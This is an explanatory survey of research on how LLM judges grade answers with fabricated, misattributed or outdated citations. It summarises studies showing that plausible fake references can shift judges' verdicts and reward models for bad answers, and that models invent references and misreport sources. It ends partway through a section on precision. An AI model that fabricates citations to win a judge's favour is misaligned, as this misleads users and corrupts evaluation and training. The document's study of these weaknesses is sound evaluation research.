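# How LLM judges handle fabricated citations and claims they cannot verify

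## What does an LLM judge see when it grades a factual answer?

An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer has prompted or trained to grade or compare other models' answers. Developers use LLM judges for much of the grading involved in comparing and training models, because human grading is slow and expensive. Many of the factual answers a judge grades cite references, but the judge often returns a score or a preference without opening any of them.

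A judge working this way can make two kinds of error. It can pass a bad citation or claim (a false acceptance), as when it credits an answer for a reference that does not exist. It can also fail a good one (a false rejection), for example by marking down a correct answer because its source is newer than the judge's training data. Both errors occur because the judge lacks the evidence it needs to check the citation or claim.

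The effect of a judge's error depends on where the judge is used. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists the main uses as comparing models, providing rewards for reinforcement learning and filtering synthetic training data. Judges also monitor deployed systems. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 52% of teams used an LLM judge, while 74% had people check the output. Some of those teams have the judge score each live response, then send the low-confidence ones to an expert and spot-check a sample of the rest. If the judge wrongly accepts a bad answer there, the expert who might have caught it may never see it. On a benchmark, the same error can rank a model too high, and in training it rewards the model for giving a bad answer.

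### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes prompts for the two basic forms of judging, pairwise and pointwise. The pairwise prompt contains an instruction, the user's question and two answers. The instruction is to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and finish with a letter for the better answer or for a tie. The pointwise prompt contains one answer, which the judge rates from 1 to 10. Accuracy is one of six considerations, and neither prompt mentions sources.

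Pointwise and pairwise judging do not always agree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 when it scores them separately, yet not prefer the first when it compares them side by side. Results for one method are therefore only a rough guide to the other.

Some prompts include a reference answer, which the judge is to treat as correct. The grader in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions, receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and labels the model's answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". For numbers, the reference includes an allowed range, so in one worked example "119k" passes and "113k" fails. With a reference answer, the judge only has to compare two short texts, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

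A reference answer can greatly reduce a judge's errors. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten math questions, each with a pair of answers shown in both orders. With the default prompt, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it had a reference answer. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked directly, but the answers in the prompt misled it. The test is small and the model is old, but the result shows that a model can know a fact and still fail to use it when grading someone else's answer.

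A reference answer helps less with citations. The judge can use it to check whether the claim is right, but not whether the cited work exists or supports the claim. An answer can match the reference word for word, cite a paper that doesn't exist, and still be graded "correct". To check the citation itself, the judge would need the source's text in its prompt, which some evaluation systems supply.

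You and colleagues put the whole arrangement into one line:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the answer under evaluation, C is everything else in the prompt (the instruction, and any reference answer or source text), and ŷ is the verdict. Such a judge is called fixed-context because it cannot fetch anything that x and C lack. It has to rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, for any missing information. That knowledge is sparser for obscure subjects and ends near the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing.

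### What a citation amounts to without search

In an invented example, a user asks how much notice a tenant must give before moving out in Arvenia, a fictional country, and a model answers, "Thirty days, under Article 14 of the Tenancy Act of 2016." A judge without search receives only the grading instruction, the question and that answer. It doesn't have the text of Article 14, so it can't check the citation against it.

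The same sentence could be right or wrong depending on the facts. Arvenia may never have passed a Tenancy Act. It may have one whose Article 14 deals with deposits. Article 14 may have required thirty days until last spring, when parliament raised the period to sixty. Or the answer may be entirely right. The judge receives an identical prompt in all four cases, so unless it learned the relevant Arvenian law in training, its verdicts can differ only by chance.

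If the model had instead written just "Thirty days," a tenant would lose the chance to look up the act, but a judge that cannot look it up would lose very little evidence. If the judge still scores the shorter answer lower than the original, this may be authority bias, which is a change in verdict caused by signs of authority, such as a citation or an expert label, rather than by evidence.

### Four faults

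The variations on the Arvenian answer correspond to four faults, and each takes a different kind of work to expose.

A fabricated citation refers to a work, page or case that does not exist. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, recalls Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 New York case in which the court sanctioned two attorneys for filing a brief with citations that ChatGPT had made up. Many fabricated citations are partly real. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, uses the term "chimeric reference" for an entry that combines parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One such entry cited Self-Refine, a real paper, with its correct identifier but with an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who followed the identifier would have found a real paper and might not have checked further.

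A misattributed citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it. Finding the source is not enough to detect the error, because someone has to read it, sometimes down to one particular page. Verma considers misattribution a harder problem than fabrication in legal work, since a database lookup catches most invented cases. Evaluators therefore test separately whether the cited source exists (an existence check) and whether it supports the claim (a support check). The support check scores claim-citation pairs, each made up of one factual claim and the source cited for it.

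An outdated citation was once sound but lacks currency, meaning that the fact or document it cites no longer held on the date the question is about. Bui and Tran Minh (2026), in *Vietnamese Legal Ontology*, traced the citations in the question-and-answer pages of Vietnam's largest legal portal. Of the 78,361 answers whose citations they could match to a law, 36% now cite one that is no longer in force. These answers come from a publisher, not a model, and many were right when they appeared; one went out of date within days. In another 2,525 instances, the current law has an article with the same number but different content, so a reader who follows the old citation finds the wrong rule. Retracted articles pose a similar problem in science. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three offline models about 161 retracted papers,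 and each model classified more than 80% of them as not retracted.

The remaining fault is an unsourced claim that the judge cannot check by other means. Unlike the other faults, it can occur even when the claim is entirely correct.

### Unverified and false

A weakly verifiable claim is one that the evidence available to the judge can neither confirm nor refute. "Thirty days" is weakly verifiable for a judge that has no information about Arvenian law, but becomes easy to verify once somebody adds the current act to the prompt, even though the claim's truth hasn't changed. "False" is a much stronger verdict because it requires evidence that contradicts the claim.

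Ordinary model output often contains claims that the available evidence neither supports nor refutes. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators compared each claim with web pages from vetted sites, judging it by the evidence as of a stated date. They labelled 48.6% of the claims supported, 13.1% refuted and 29.2% "not enough information". The remaining 9.1% were opinions and other statements that cannot be true or false.

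The annotators had about nine candidate pages per claim, and only two claims had none, so failed searches do not explain the undecided share. A claim left the undecided group if even one annotator found a relevant passage, which lowered the share. Searching only vetted sites raised it, because a wider search would have resolved some of the undecided claims.

A second measurement shows how much a model's score depends on the treatment of claims the judge cannot verify. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had gpt-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from parametric knowledge alone, then used gpt-4.1-nano as a judge to compare claims with Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% contradicted and 30.5% neither. The accuracy of gpt-5-mini is about 98% if only supported and contradicted claims are counted, but 68% if every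 unsupported claim is counted as an error. A judge whose prompt allows only "correct" and "incorrect" has to give the undecided 30% one of those labels, and it will mislabel many claims whichever it chooses.

### How common the faults are

The largest count of fabricated citations comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and the journal archive PubMed Central. They searched for each title in an index built from two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that were not academic works and tried again to read the titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched for the rest on Google Scholar.

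What still had no match was not automatically an invention. Badly parsed titles and obscure journals produce unmatched references too, and did so long before ChatGPT. The unmatched share held fairly steady until late 2022 and then climbed, so the team took the earlier level as ordinary error and counted only the excess above it as hallucinated. For August 2025, the last month of data, the estimates were:

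| Corpus | Excess as a share of references | Hallucinated citations in the month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued through the last four months of 2025, the total for the year comes to 146,932. This is a population-level estimate, and the method cannot identify which individual references are fake. It is probably too low, because the method counts a reference with a real title and invented authors as genuine. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares it with another large audit, of 125.6 million references in biomedical papers, and finds that both suggest the problem is already widespread and gets past editors.

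Failure to find a source is weak evidence that somebody invented it. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to a source. He withdrew the figure in November. His software had read the references from PDF files and garbled many of them, and none of the 939 citations he had labelled "phantoms" corresponded to a fabricated reference. A new audit using the papers' source files found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%.

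Fabricated references are also more common in the answers a judge grades than in published papers. Authors and editors can remove bad references before publication, whereas a judge usually grades an answer as the model wrote it. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, models hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they produced. Those models are now old, and the range is too wide to give a typical rate.

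The audit could not count misattributed citations, though its authors believe these outnumber invented ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), supports that belief. It put legal questions to 15 models without web access, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The answers to 350 of the free-text questions contained 5,140 numbered citations of legal norms (statutes, articles and similar rules). Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% named a real norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6% named a norm that does not exist. Accuracy varied widely between models, with 90.3% of GPT-5.4's citations correct compared with 23.1% of Nemotron 49B's.

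The way laws are numbered probably explains part of the imbalance. A model that half remembers a statute and guesses the article number will usually name an article that exists, whereas a guessed title for a scientific paper usually matches no real paper. The ratio in Colombian law can't be assumed to hold in medicine or physics.

These figures also call for care because an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, classified the citations, including its own. A legal team checked the cited norms in a sample of answers and agreed with the judge in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a misattributed or invented citation. That check supports the combined share of faulty citations, 46.8%. It did not test the split between the two types, so GPT-5.4 may have mistaken some invented norms for real ones and counted them as misattributed. But even if there were ten times as many invented citations as it found, misattributed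 ones would still be nearly twice as common.

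## Do judges reward invented or irrelevant citations?

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) added invented citations to answers and checked whether six LLM judges changed their verdicts. The experiment was part of CALM, a framework that tests LLM judges for twelve kinds of bias. The judges are now old, but the experiment is a useful starting point because it shows how hard the effect is to measure.

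### A fake citation in one of two answers

Ye and colleagues tested for authority bias using 150 pairs of answers from public preference datasets, which mark the better answer in each pair. They had GPT-4-Turbo invent three kinds of reference: a book, a quotation from a famous person and a web address. The prompt for the book requested a plausible source. They inserted each reference into one answer, left the other unchanged, and asked the judge to compare the two again.

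A judge may change its verdict even without a new citation, because at the settings they used its output varies from run to run. They therefore also repeated the original comparison with nothing changed. This gives two rates:

Robustness rate = (1/n) Σ 1[yᵢ = yᵢ(cited)]

Consistency rate = (1/n) Σ 1[yᵢ = yᵢ(repeat)]

Here n is the number of pairs, and yᵢ is the judge's first verdict on pair i. yᵢ(cited) is the verdict after the fake citation is added, and yᵢ(repeat) is the verdict when the unchanged pair is judged again. 1[...] equals 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they differ, so each rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same. The consistency rate measures ordinary noise, and the gap between the two rates roughly estimates the fake citation's effect.

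| Judge | Robustness rate | Consistency rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.662 | 0.906 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4o | 0.787 | 0.925 | 0.138 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.779 | 0.904 | 0.125 |
| GLM-4 | 0.796 | 0.884 | 0.088 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.865 | 0.915 | 0.050 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.010 |

GPT-4o's robustness rate of 0.787 means its verdict changed in about 32 of 150 pairs after the fake citation was added. A plain repeat would change about 11, so the citation accounts for roughly 21 changes. ChatGPT changed about 51 verdicts after the citation and would change about 14 on a plain repeat, which leaves about 37. For GPT-4-Turbo, the numbers are about 23 and 22, so almost all of its apparent sensitivity was noise. With only 150 pairs, chance could also explain the five-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

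Every judge changed fewer verdicts in response to fake web addresses than to fake books or quotations. The average robustness rate across the six judges was 0.82 for web addresses, 0.78 for books and 0.77 for quotations. Ye and colleagues suggest that web addresses have less effect because they are short and familiar to the models. A quotation also adds a sentence of content to the answer. The study did not test adding an equally long sentence without a source, so some of the effect of quotations may come from the extra text.

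### What a changed verdict means

The robustness rate counts changes in a judge's choice in either direction. If one answer in a pair gains a fake book reference, a judge may switch to that answer, which is a reward, or away from it, which is a penalty. Both changes lower the rate by the same amount.

A changed verdict does not necessarily mean that the judge rewarded the citation. Ye and colleagues describe adding the citation to the weaker answer, but the judges often disagreed with the datasets about which answer was weaker. Even when they were prompted to solve the problem step by step first, ChatGPT's verdicts matched the datasets' labels in only 56% of pairs and GPT-4o's in 70%. So in many pairs the judge probably preferred the "weaker" answer from the start, and adding a citation to that answer could change the verdict only by counting against it.

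The paper's only printed example is also ambiguous. A user asks whether extreme poverty has risen or fallen in recent decades, and both answers correctly say that it has fallen. One explains why many people believe otherwise, and the other gives World Bank figures. GPT-3.5 first preferred the explanation, then switched to the figures when a fake web address was added after them. Ye and colleagues say that it used the fake reference to justify the switch, but it praised the World Bank statistics, which were in the answer both times. GPT-3.5 also changes about 9% of its verdicts when it judges the same answers again unaltered, so the fake address may not have caused this switch.

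Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, criticize CALM's measure because, without a correct verdict to compare against, it cannot separate bias from ordinary mistakes. Their benchmark adds the citation to the answer that human annotators rejected and counts only the pairs that the judge got right without it, so any change of verdict is a switch to the answer with the citation.

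Another problem is that an unchanged verdict isn't always right. CALM treats it as ideal, assuming that adding a citation doesn't change an answer's quality. But a fabricated citation makes an answer worse. If two answers are otherwise equally good, a judge that spots the fabrication should switch to the answer without it, and CALM would record that switch as bias.

### Scoring one answer at a time

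A later experiment with pointwise judging seems to contradict CALM. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that bad references greatly lowered an answer's score. They tested three general models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and three smaller models trained specifically for judging (JudgeLM, Con-J and CompassJudger-2). Each judge scored answers to 50 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Every question had one clean answer and eleven variants, each with a different bias added.

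With GPT-4o as the judge, the clean answers averaged 9.12. Adding an incorrect or irrelevant reference lowered the average to 3.94, about as much as adding a factual error did (4.00). Padding the answers with extra words lowered it only to 8.78. Across the six judges, almost every kind of added bias lowered the average score.

The drop to 3.94 came from GPT-4o, which also had the second-largest gap in CALM's test, so newer models don't explain the conflict with CALM.

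The difference between pairwise and pointwise judging explains some of the discrepancy. CALM's changed verdicts may include penalties, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. A slight preference can also change a pairwise verdict between two similar answers, though it might barely affect an average score. But the format alone seems unlikely to turn a small reward into a loss of five points.

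The design of the pointwise test also made a reward hard to detect. Gao and colleagues started with 142 questions and kept the 50 whose clean answers had scored highest. Those answers averaged 9.12 out of 10, so persuasive references could have raised the average by at most 0.88 points.

The results most likely differ because the bad references were easier to spot in one study than in the other. CALM's instructions called for a plausible source, so a judge without search could find little wrong with it. Gao and colleagues used references that were incorrect or unrelated to the question, and a judge can spot an unrelated reference just by reading the answer. In their main prompt, they also gave the judge detailed criteria and told it to reason before scoring.

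However, the 3.94 average appears to conflict with how the researchers selected the biased variants. GPT-4o wrote and scored these variants, and any that scored below 9 went back for rewriting. Every variant in the test should therefore have already scored at least 9, yet GPT-4o later gave the ones with bad references an average of 3.94. A different prompt at the filtering stage probably doesn't account for this, because GPT-4o's average scores differed by less than one point when the researchers compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one on other answers. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The result is reasonable evidence that a visibly bad reference can lower an answer's score by many points, but it is a poor guide to how many.

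A lower score also doesn't prove that the judge detected a bad source. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge comparing research ideas treated a citation as a sign that the idea lacked originality. A judge that does this can rank an idea that acknowledges earlier work below one that hides it.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether biased answers are harmful as training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on small sets of clean or biased answers, and two judges scored its replies to the remaining 92 of the original 142 questions. GPT-4o gave 8.86 to the version trained on 50 clean answers, 8.46 to the one trained on 50 biased answers, and 8.06 to the model without this training. JudgeLM scored the biased version slightly higher than the clean one (8.57 to 8.51), and the biased version's lead was larger with only ten training answers (8.70 to 8.41).

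The researchers suggest that JudgeLM may reward features such as long explanations and authoritative-sounding references, but their data don't establish this. They describe the training answers as "implicitly biased", a category that in their scheme covers length, tone and style but not references, so the training set may have contained few fake sources or none. And on two harder question sets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, JudgeLM preferred the model trained on clean answers.

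### Newer judges and wrong answers

Rewarding invented citations does the most damage when it leads a judge to choose a false answer over a true one. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 pairs of right and wrong answers built from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Another model rewrote the wrong answers to include invented citations, names of institutions and scholarly jargon. The right answers had none of these.

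Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer in 78.8% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 51.0%. Random guessing would be right in about 50% of pairs.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the citations. The wrong answers also gained jargon, the rewriting may have weakened the right answers, and the paper gives no accuracy for the same pairs before rewriting. A companion test also used 500 pairs from TruthfulQA, but made the wrong answers sound certain and the right ones hesitant. The same judges were still right in 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of pairs. They could usually tell true from false on questions of this sort, so the citations and jargon together probably caused most of the extra errors.

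Adding a warning about this bias to the prompt raised accuracy to 90.6% for Claude, 82.8% for gpt-oss and 74.8% for Gemma. Asking the judge to review its own verdict for bias helped less for all three. The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 original errors, while the review corrected only 28. During the review, Claude typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Like GPT-4 on the math problems that Zheng and colleagues used, Claude had the knowledge it needed but did not apply it to the verdict.

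The warning may help less in practice. In this test the answer with citations was always wrong, so a judge could improve its accuracy just by distrusting citations. Yin and colleagues did not measure how often a warned judge would reject a correct answer with a sound source. That risk matters because citations can cause errors in both directions. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) found in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* that adding citations, real or fabricated, raised error rates in seven models.

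### Citations in unaltered answers

In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately added the citations to the answers. Ordinary answers cite sources for better reasons, and their citations vary in less obvious ways. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied which citation features correlate with winning a pairwise comparison, both for people and for LLM judges.

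The study used two collections of answers to scientific questions. SciArena supplied 12,249 comparisons between answers from 23 models, with votes from 102 researchers. ResearchQA supplied 169 comparisons between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with votes from annotators who had or were pursuing PhDs. The voters could open the cited sources, but the four LLM judges could not, although they were prompted to consider "appropriate use of citations". Three of the judges were general models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B. The fourth, Skywork-Critic 70B, is trained to judge answers and supply rewards. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

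Four features describe the citations:

- **Diversity** is how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. The formula is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four sources once each scores 2. One that cites a single source four times scores 0.
- **Count** is the total number of citations, including repeats.
- **Age** is the average of ln(2026 − publication year), so a higher value means older sources. Only SciArena has the dates.
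- **Mismatch** is the number of citations in the text with no entry in the reference list, or the reverse. Hou and colleagues measured it only in ResearchQA.

A simple comparison of winners and losers could mislead. If a strong model happens to cite more sources, its wins would seem to come from the citations. Hou and colleagues therefore fitted mixed-effects models, a kind of regression that can estimate the average effect of each feature while allowing for differences between groups:

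logit P(A wins) = Xβ + Zu

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. X holds the differences between answers A and B on each feature, and β holds the average effects. Zu adjusts for groups, such as the models that wrote the answers and the subject of the question. X also covers each answer's length and how much of its content the other answer lacks, which helps separate the effects of citations from those of longer or fuller answers.

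The table shows the change in A's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its lead over B on a feature grows by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Judge | SciArena: diversity | SciArena: count | SciArena: age | ResearchQA: diversity | ResearchQA: count | ResearchQA: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8* | −3.5* | +0.7 | +11.7* | −6.5* | −10.1* |
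| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5* | −2.1* | −0.4 | +7.8* | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2* | +1.4 | −0.4 | +8.8* | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2* | −0.4 | −0.5 | +4.4 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0* | −12.8* | −0.6 | +0.3 | −2.3 | +1.2 |

All four judges favored diverse sources on SciArena about three to four times as strongly as people did. This preference is not necessarily a mistake, because an answer that draws on more sources may be better in ways the other features don't measure. But on ResearchQA, people valued diversity more than any of the judges did, though 169 comparisons are too few for precise estimates.

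The judges did not generally reward a larger number of citations. When diversity is held fixed, a higher count mostly means citing the same sources again, which people disliked in both collections. Llama also penalized this on SciArena, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference. Skywork penalized it by far the most on SciArena, by 12.8 points, but showed no clear effect on ResearchQA. Neither people nor judges showed a significant preference for newer or older sources.

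Mismatches are the best test of how closely the judges looked. A reader can spot one within the answer itself, such as when the text cites source 7 but the reference list stops at 6. People marked such answers down by about 10 points. None of the LLM judges showed a clear penalty, and their confidence intervals rule out one as large as 10 points. Visible faults in the references therefore do not always lower a judge's assessment of an answer, regardless of how GPT-4o treated irrelevant references in the pointwise test.

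These results are correlations, but Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment on the ResearchQA answers. They damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair without changing its text. All four judges became less likely to choose an answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points, when its references had future publication years, wrong past years, or titles with shuffled words. Swapping the web addresses between references had a smaller effect of 2.0 to 4.0 points, significant only for Gemma and Skywork.

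The judges clearly reacted to the reference list, but probably not because they were checking it. Every judge penalized wrong past years more than future years, even though a future date is an obvious error and spotting a wrong past year requires knowing the paper. Perhaps the random past years made the research look out of date, although the SciArena results show no clear preference for newer sources. The weak reaction to swapped addresses is easier to understand, since many addresses contain little that a judge could match to a title.

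### How people respond to irrelevant citations

Human votes often serve as the standard for LLM judges, so it matters whether people also reward irrelevant citations. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 public votes on pairs of answers by models with web search, and found that answers citing more sources were more likely to win.

To test whether citation quality mattered, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash divide the answers in about 800 conversations into claim-citation pairs. Gemini compared each claim with the cited page and labeled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Human experts checked a subset of the labels. The researchers then added the number of citations of each type to a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the chance that one answer beats another.

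An answer with one standard deviation more supporting citations than an otherwise equal answer has a 57.2% chance of winning (coefficient 0.29). The same lead in irrelevant citations gives it a 56.7% chance (coefficient 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

The coefficients don't quite show that one irrelevant citation helps an answer as much as one supporting citation, because they are measured in standard deviations and the two types may vary by different amounts from answer to answer. The "irrelevant" group also includes near misses, where the page covers a related subject or differs slightly from the claim. The analysis is correlational, so answers with many citations may have won for other reasons. Still, if voters had been checking the sources, irrelevant citations should have done noticeably worse than supporting ones.

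The public votes in Search Arena differ from those of the researchers in SciArena, who preferred answers with fewer citations. Part of the difference may come from measurement, because Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, which combines the diversity that researchers liked with the repetition they disliked. Visitors to Search Arena were also asking their own questions, often about everyday matters, and may have had little reason to open the links.

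An LLM judge that agrees with human votes may therefore have learned the same weakness. Search Arena's voters gave little sign of recognizing misattributed citations, so high agreement with them would not show that a judge can recognize one.

### Where the effect appears

The best evidence that judges reward invented citations comes from pairwise comparisons in which the source sounds plausible and the judge can't look it up. The effect varies widely between models. It was close to zero for GPT-4-Turbo in 2024, but in a 2026 test Gemma 4 did no better than chance when the wrong answers had fake citations and jargon. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the two other models in that test, but still chose the wrong answer in about a fifth of pairs.

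In pointwise judging, incorrect or irrelevant references lowered scores. It is still unknown whether a plausible fake reference raises them. To find out, researchers would need to start with answers of middling quality, which have room to gain points, and score each one with no source, a real source and a plausible fake.

Models trained specifically to judge also show no consistent bias for or against citations. Skywork strongly disfavored answers with many citations on SciArena but not on ResearchQA, and the evidence that JudgeLM favors authoritative references is weak. In ordinary scientific answers, the judges' most consistent preference was for a wider range of sources. They could not open those sources, so this preference offers little protection against misattributed citations.

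## Can a judge tell a real source from an invented one?

In those experiments, the judges chose between answers or scored them. Other researchers have asked models directly whether a particular source exists. From memory alone, the best models catch about nine in ten faulty references, but they also reject some real ones, and several models reject most of the real ones. When fabrications are rare, most of the references these models flag are real.

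### Why memory is a poor guide

A fabricated reference has the same form as a real one. Suppose the answer about Arvenian tenants had cited "Marlow and Deane (2019), 'Notice Periods and Tenant Mobility', *Journal of Arvenian Law* 12(3)". This invented entry has authors, a year, a title on the right subject and a volume number. A judge could flag a future date or a garbled title, but this entry has neither.

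Models easily invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search, and the five released in 2026 fabricated the reference in 35.3% of their responses. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, collected 17,443 citations from four older models, including GPT-4o. Some prompts, such as those restricting publication years, sharply reduced the share of citations that matched real works. The citations remained well formed, so their format did not show which ones failed to match.

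A judge without search therefore has to rely on its training to recognize real works, but most works appear in only a few training documents. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, the real works that GPT-5-mini cited had a median of 1,036 citations, and those that GPT-4o-mini cited had a median of 743. Most published papers have far fewer. A model may recognize works it wouldn't cite, so these figures probably understate the range of works a judge can recognize, but they show that its memory is strongest for highly cited works.

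A judge's failure to recall a work is weak evidence that the work does not exist. Suppose a judge recognizes 30% of real works and never mistakes an invented work for one it knows. It recognizes none of the invented works, but it also fails to recognize 70% of the real ones. An invented work is therefore only about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as likely as a real one to go unrecognized. If 5% of references are invented, an unrecognized reference has only about a 7% chance of being invented.

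### Twelve models without search

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well twelve models can spot faulty references from memory. A faulty reference either cites a work that does not exist or gives wrong details for a real one, such as the wrong authors. The main test set has 513 real references and 606 faulty ones, and each model saw one reference at a time. Nearly all the real ones are papers from five leading machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made many of the faulty ones by altering real references, had a model write some, and collected others from published papers.

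Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the faulty references and wrongly rejected 16.1% of the real ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% of the faulty references but rejected 70.2% of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 5.0% of the real references but missed more than half of the faulty ones.

Most models caught nearly all the crude faults, such as placeholder author names and conferences that do not exist. They had the most trouble with real titles with one or two words changed, and with real papers listed under another paper's authors. A judge can catch these only if it remembers the exact title or who wrote the paper. GPT-5.1 caught at least 74% of every other main type, including realistic references to invented works. These catch rates overstate how well it tells real references from fake ones, because it also rejected 41.1% of the real ones.

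The researchers repeated the test with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them newer than the models' training data. GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected 75.9% of these papers, up from 41.1% in the earlier test, and eight of the twelve models rejected between 59.5% and 88.7%. Those eight models seem to have treated unfamiliar papers as invented ones.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which have later knowledge cutoffs, rejected only 7.3% and 12.0% of the newer papers. They may be better at allowing for what they don't know, or they may have seen the papers' database records in training. A follow-up test of whether Opus could name a paper's authors from its title alone points to the first explanation, but Kim and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

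The exact rates are less stable than the ranking of the models. In a smaller test with four models, rewording the prompt changed a model's false rejection rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly changed their ranking. Opus 4.7 rejected 7.2% of real references from the main set in May 2026 but 15.4% in September. Developers and hosting services can change a model without changing its name, so an evaluator who relies on an old test may be using a judge that has since changed.

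People who build such tests can mistake real papers for faulty ones, just as the models do. When Kim and colleagues rechecked their own labels against live databases, they found that 27 papers they had labeled as faulty in the main set were real. Sonnet had flagged 19 of these and Opus 8.

### How a judge can catch almost everything and know almost nothing

A high detection rate can come from calling nearly every reference fake. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 2,500 faulty references and 3,586 real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the most faulty references, 2,475 (99.0%), but it also rejected 3,364 of the real ones (93.8%).

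Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was therefore:

(2,475 + 222) / 6,086 = 44.3%

The 222 are the real references Sonnet accepted. Sonnet scored below the 50% or so expected from a coin toss because it called almost everything fake in a test set where most references were real. A judge that rejected every reference would have scored 41.1%. Sonnet still rejected faulty references slightly more often than real ones, so it was not worse than random at telling them apart.

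Precision is the share of rejected references that are actually faulty, so it measures how far a user can trust a rejection. Sonnet 4.5's precision was 42.4% (2,475 of 5,839). Rejecting references at random would have given about 41.1%, the share of faulty references in the test set.

The same model did much better on a second set of 467 faulty references from real manuscripts and 2,889 genuine ones. It caught 74.7% of the faulty references and rejected 26.2% of the genuine ones. GPT-5.2 did worse on the second set, rejecting 47.7% of the genuine references after rejecting none of the 3,586 in the first. The cause of these swings is unclear, and they make results on either set a poor guide to how these two models would do on a third.

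It is also unclear how much the models relied on memory rather than searching. When Shi and colleagues tried some of the models through their web interfaces, the models did not reliably search even when told to, and the researchers could not trace where any evidence had come from.

A judge that searches can still misread the results. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tests models on legal citations, including real cases missing from CourtListener, a free database of US court records. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these cases as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and a Claude Code agent with Opus 4.8 flagged 10.9%. The weaker models apparently took a case's absence from one database as a sign that it did not exist, much as models without search treat sources they don't remember.

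### What happens when fabrications are rare

Test sets contain far more faulty references than most published papers do. To estimate a judge's precision elsewhere, let p be the share of references that are faulty, d the share of faulty references that the judge catches, and f the share of real references that it rejects. Then:

Precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

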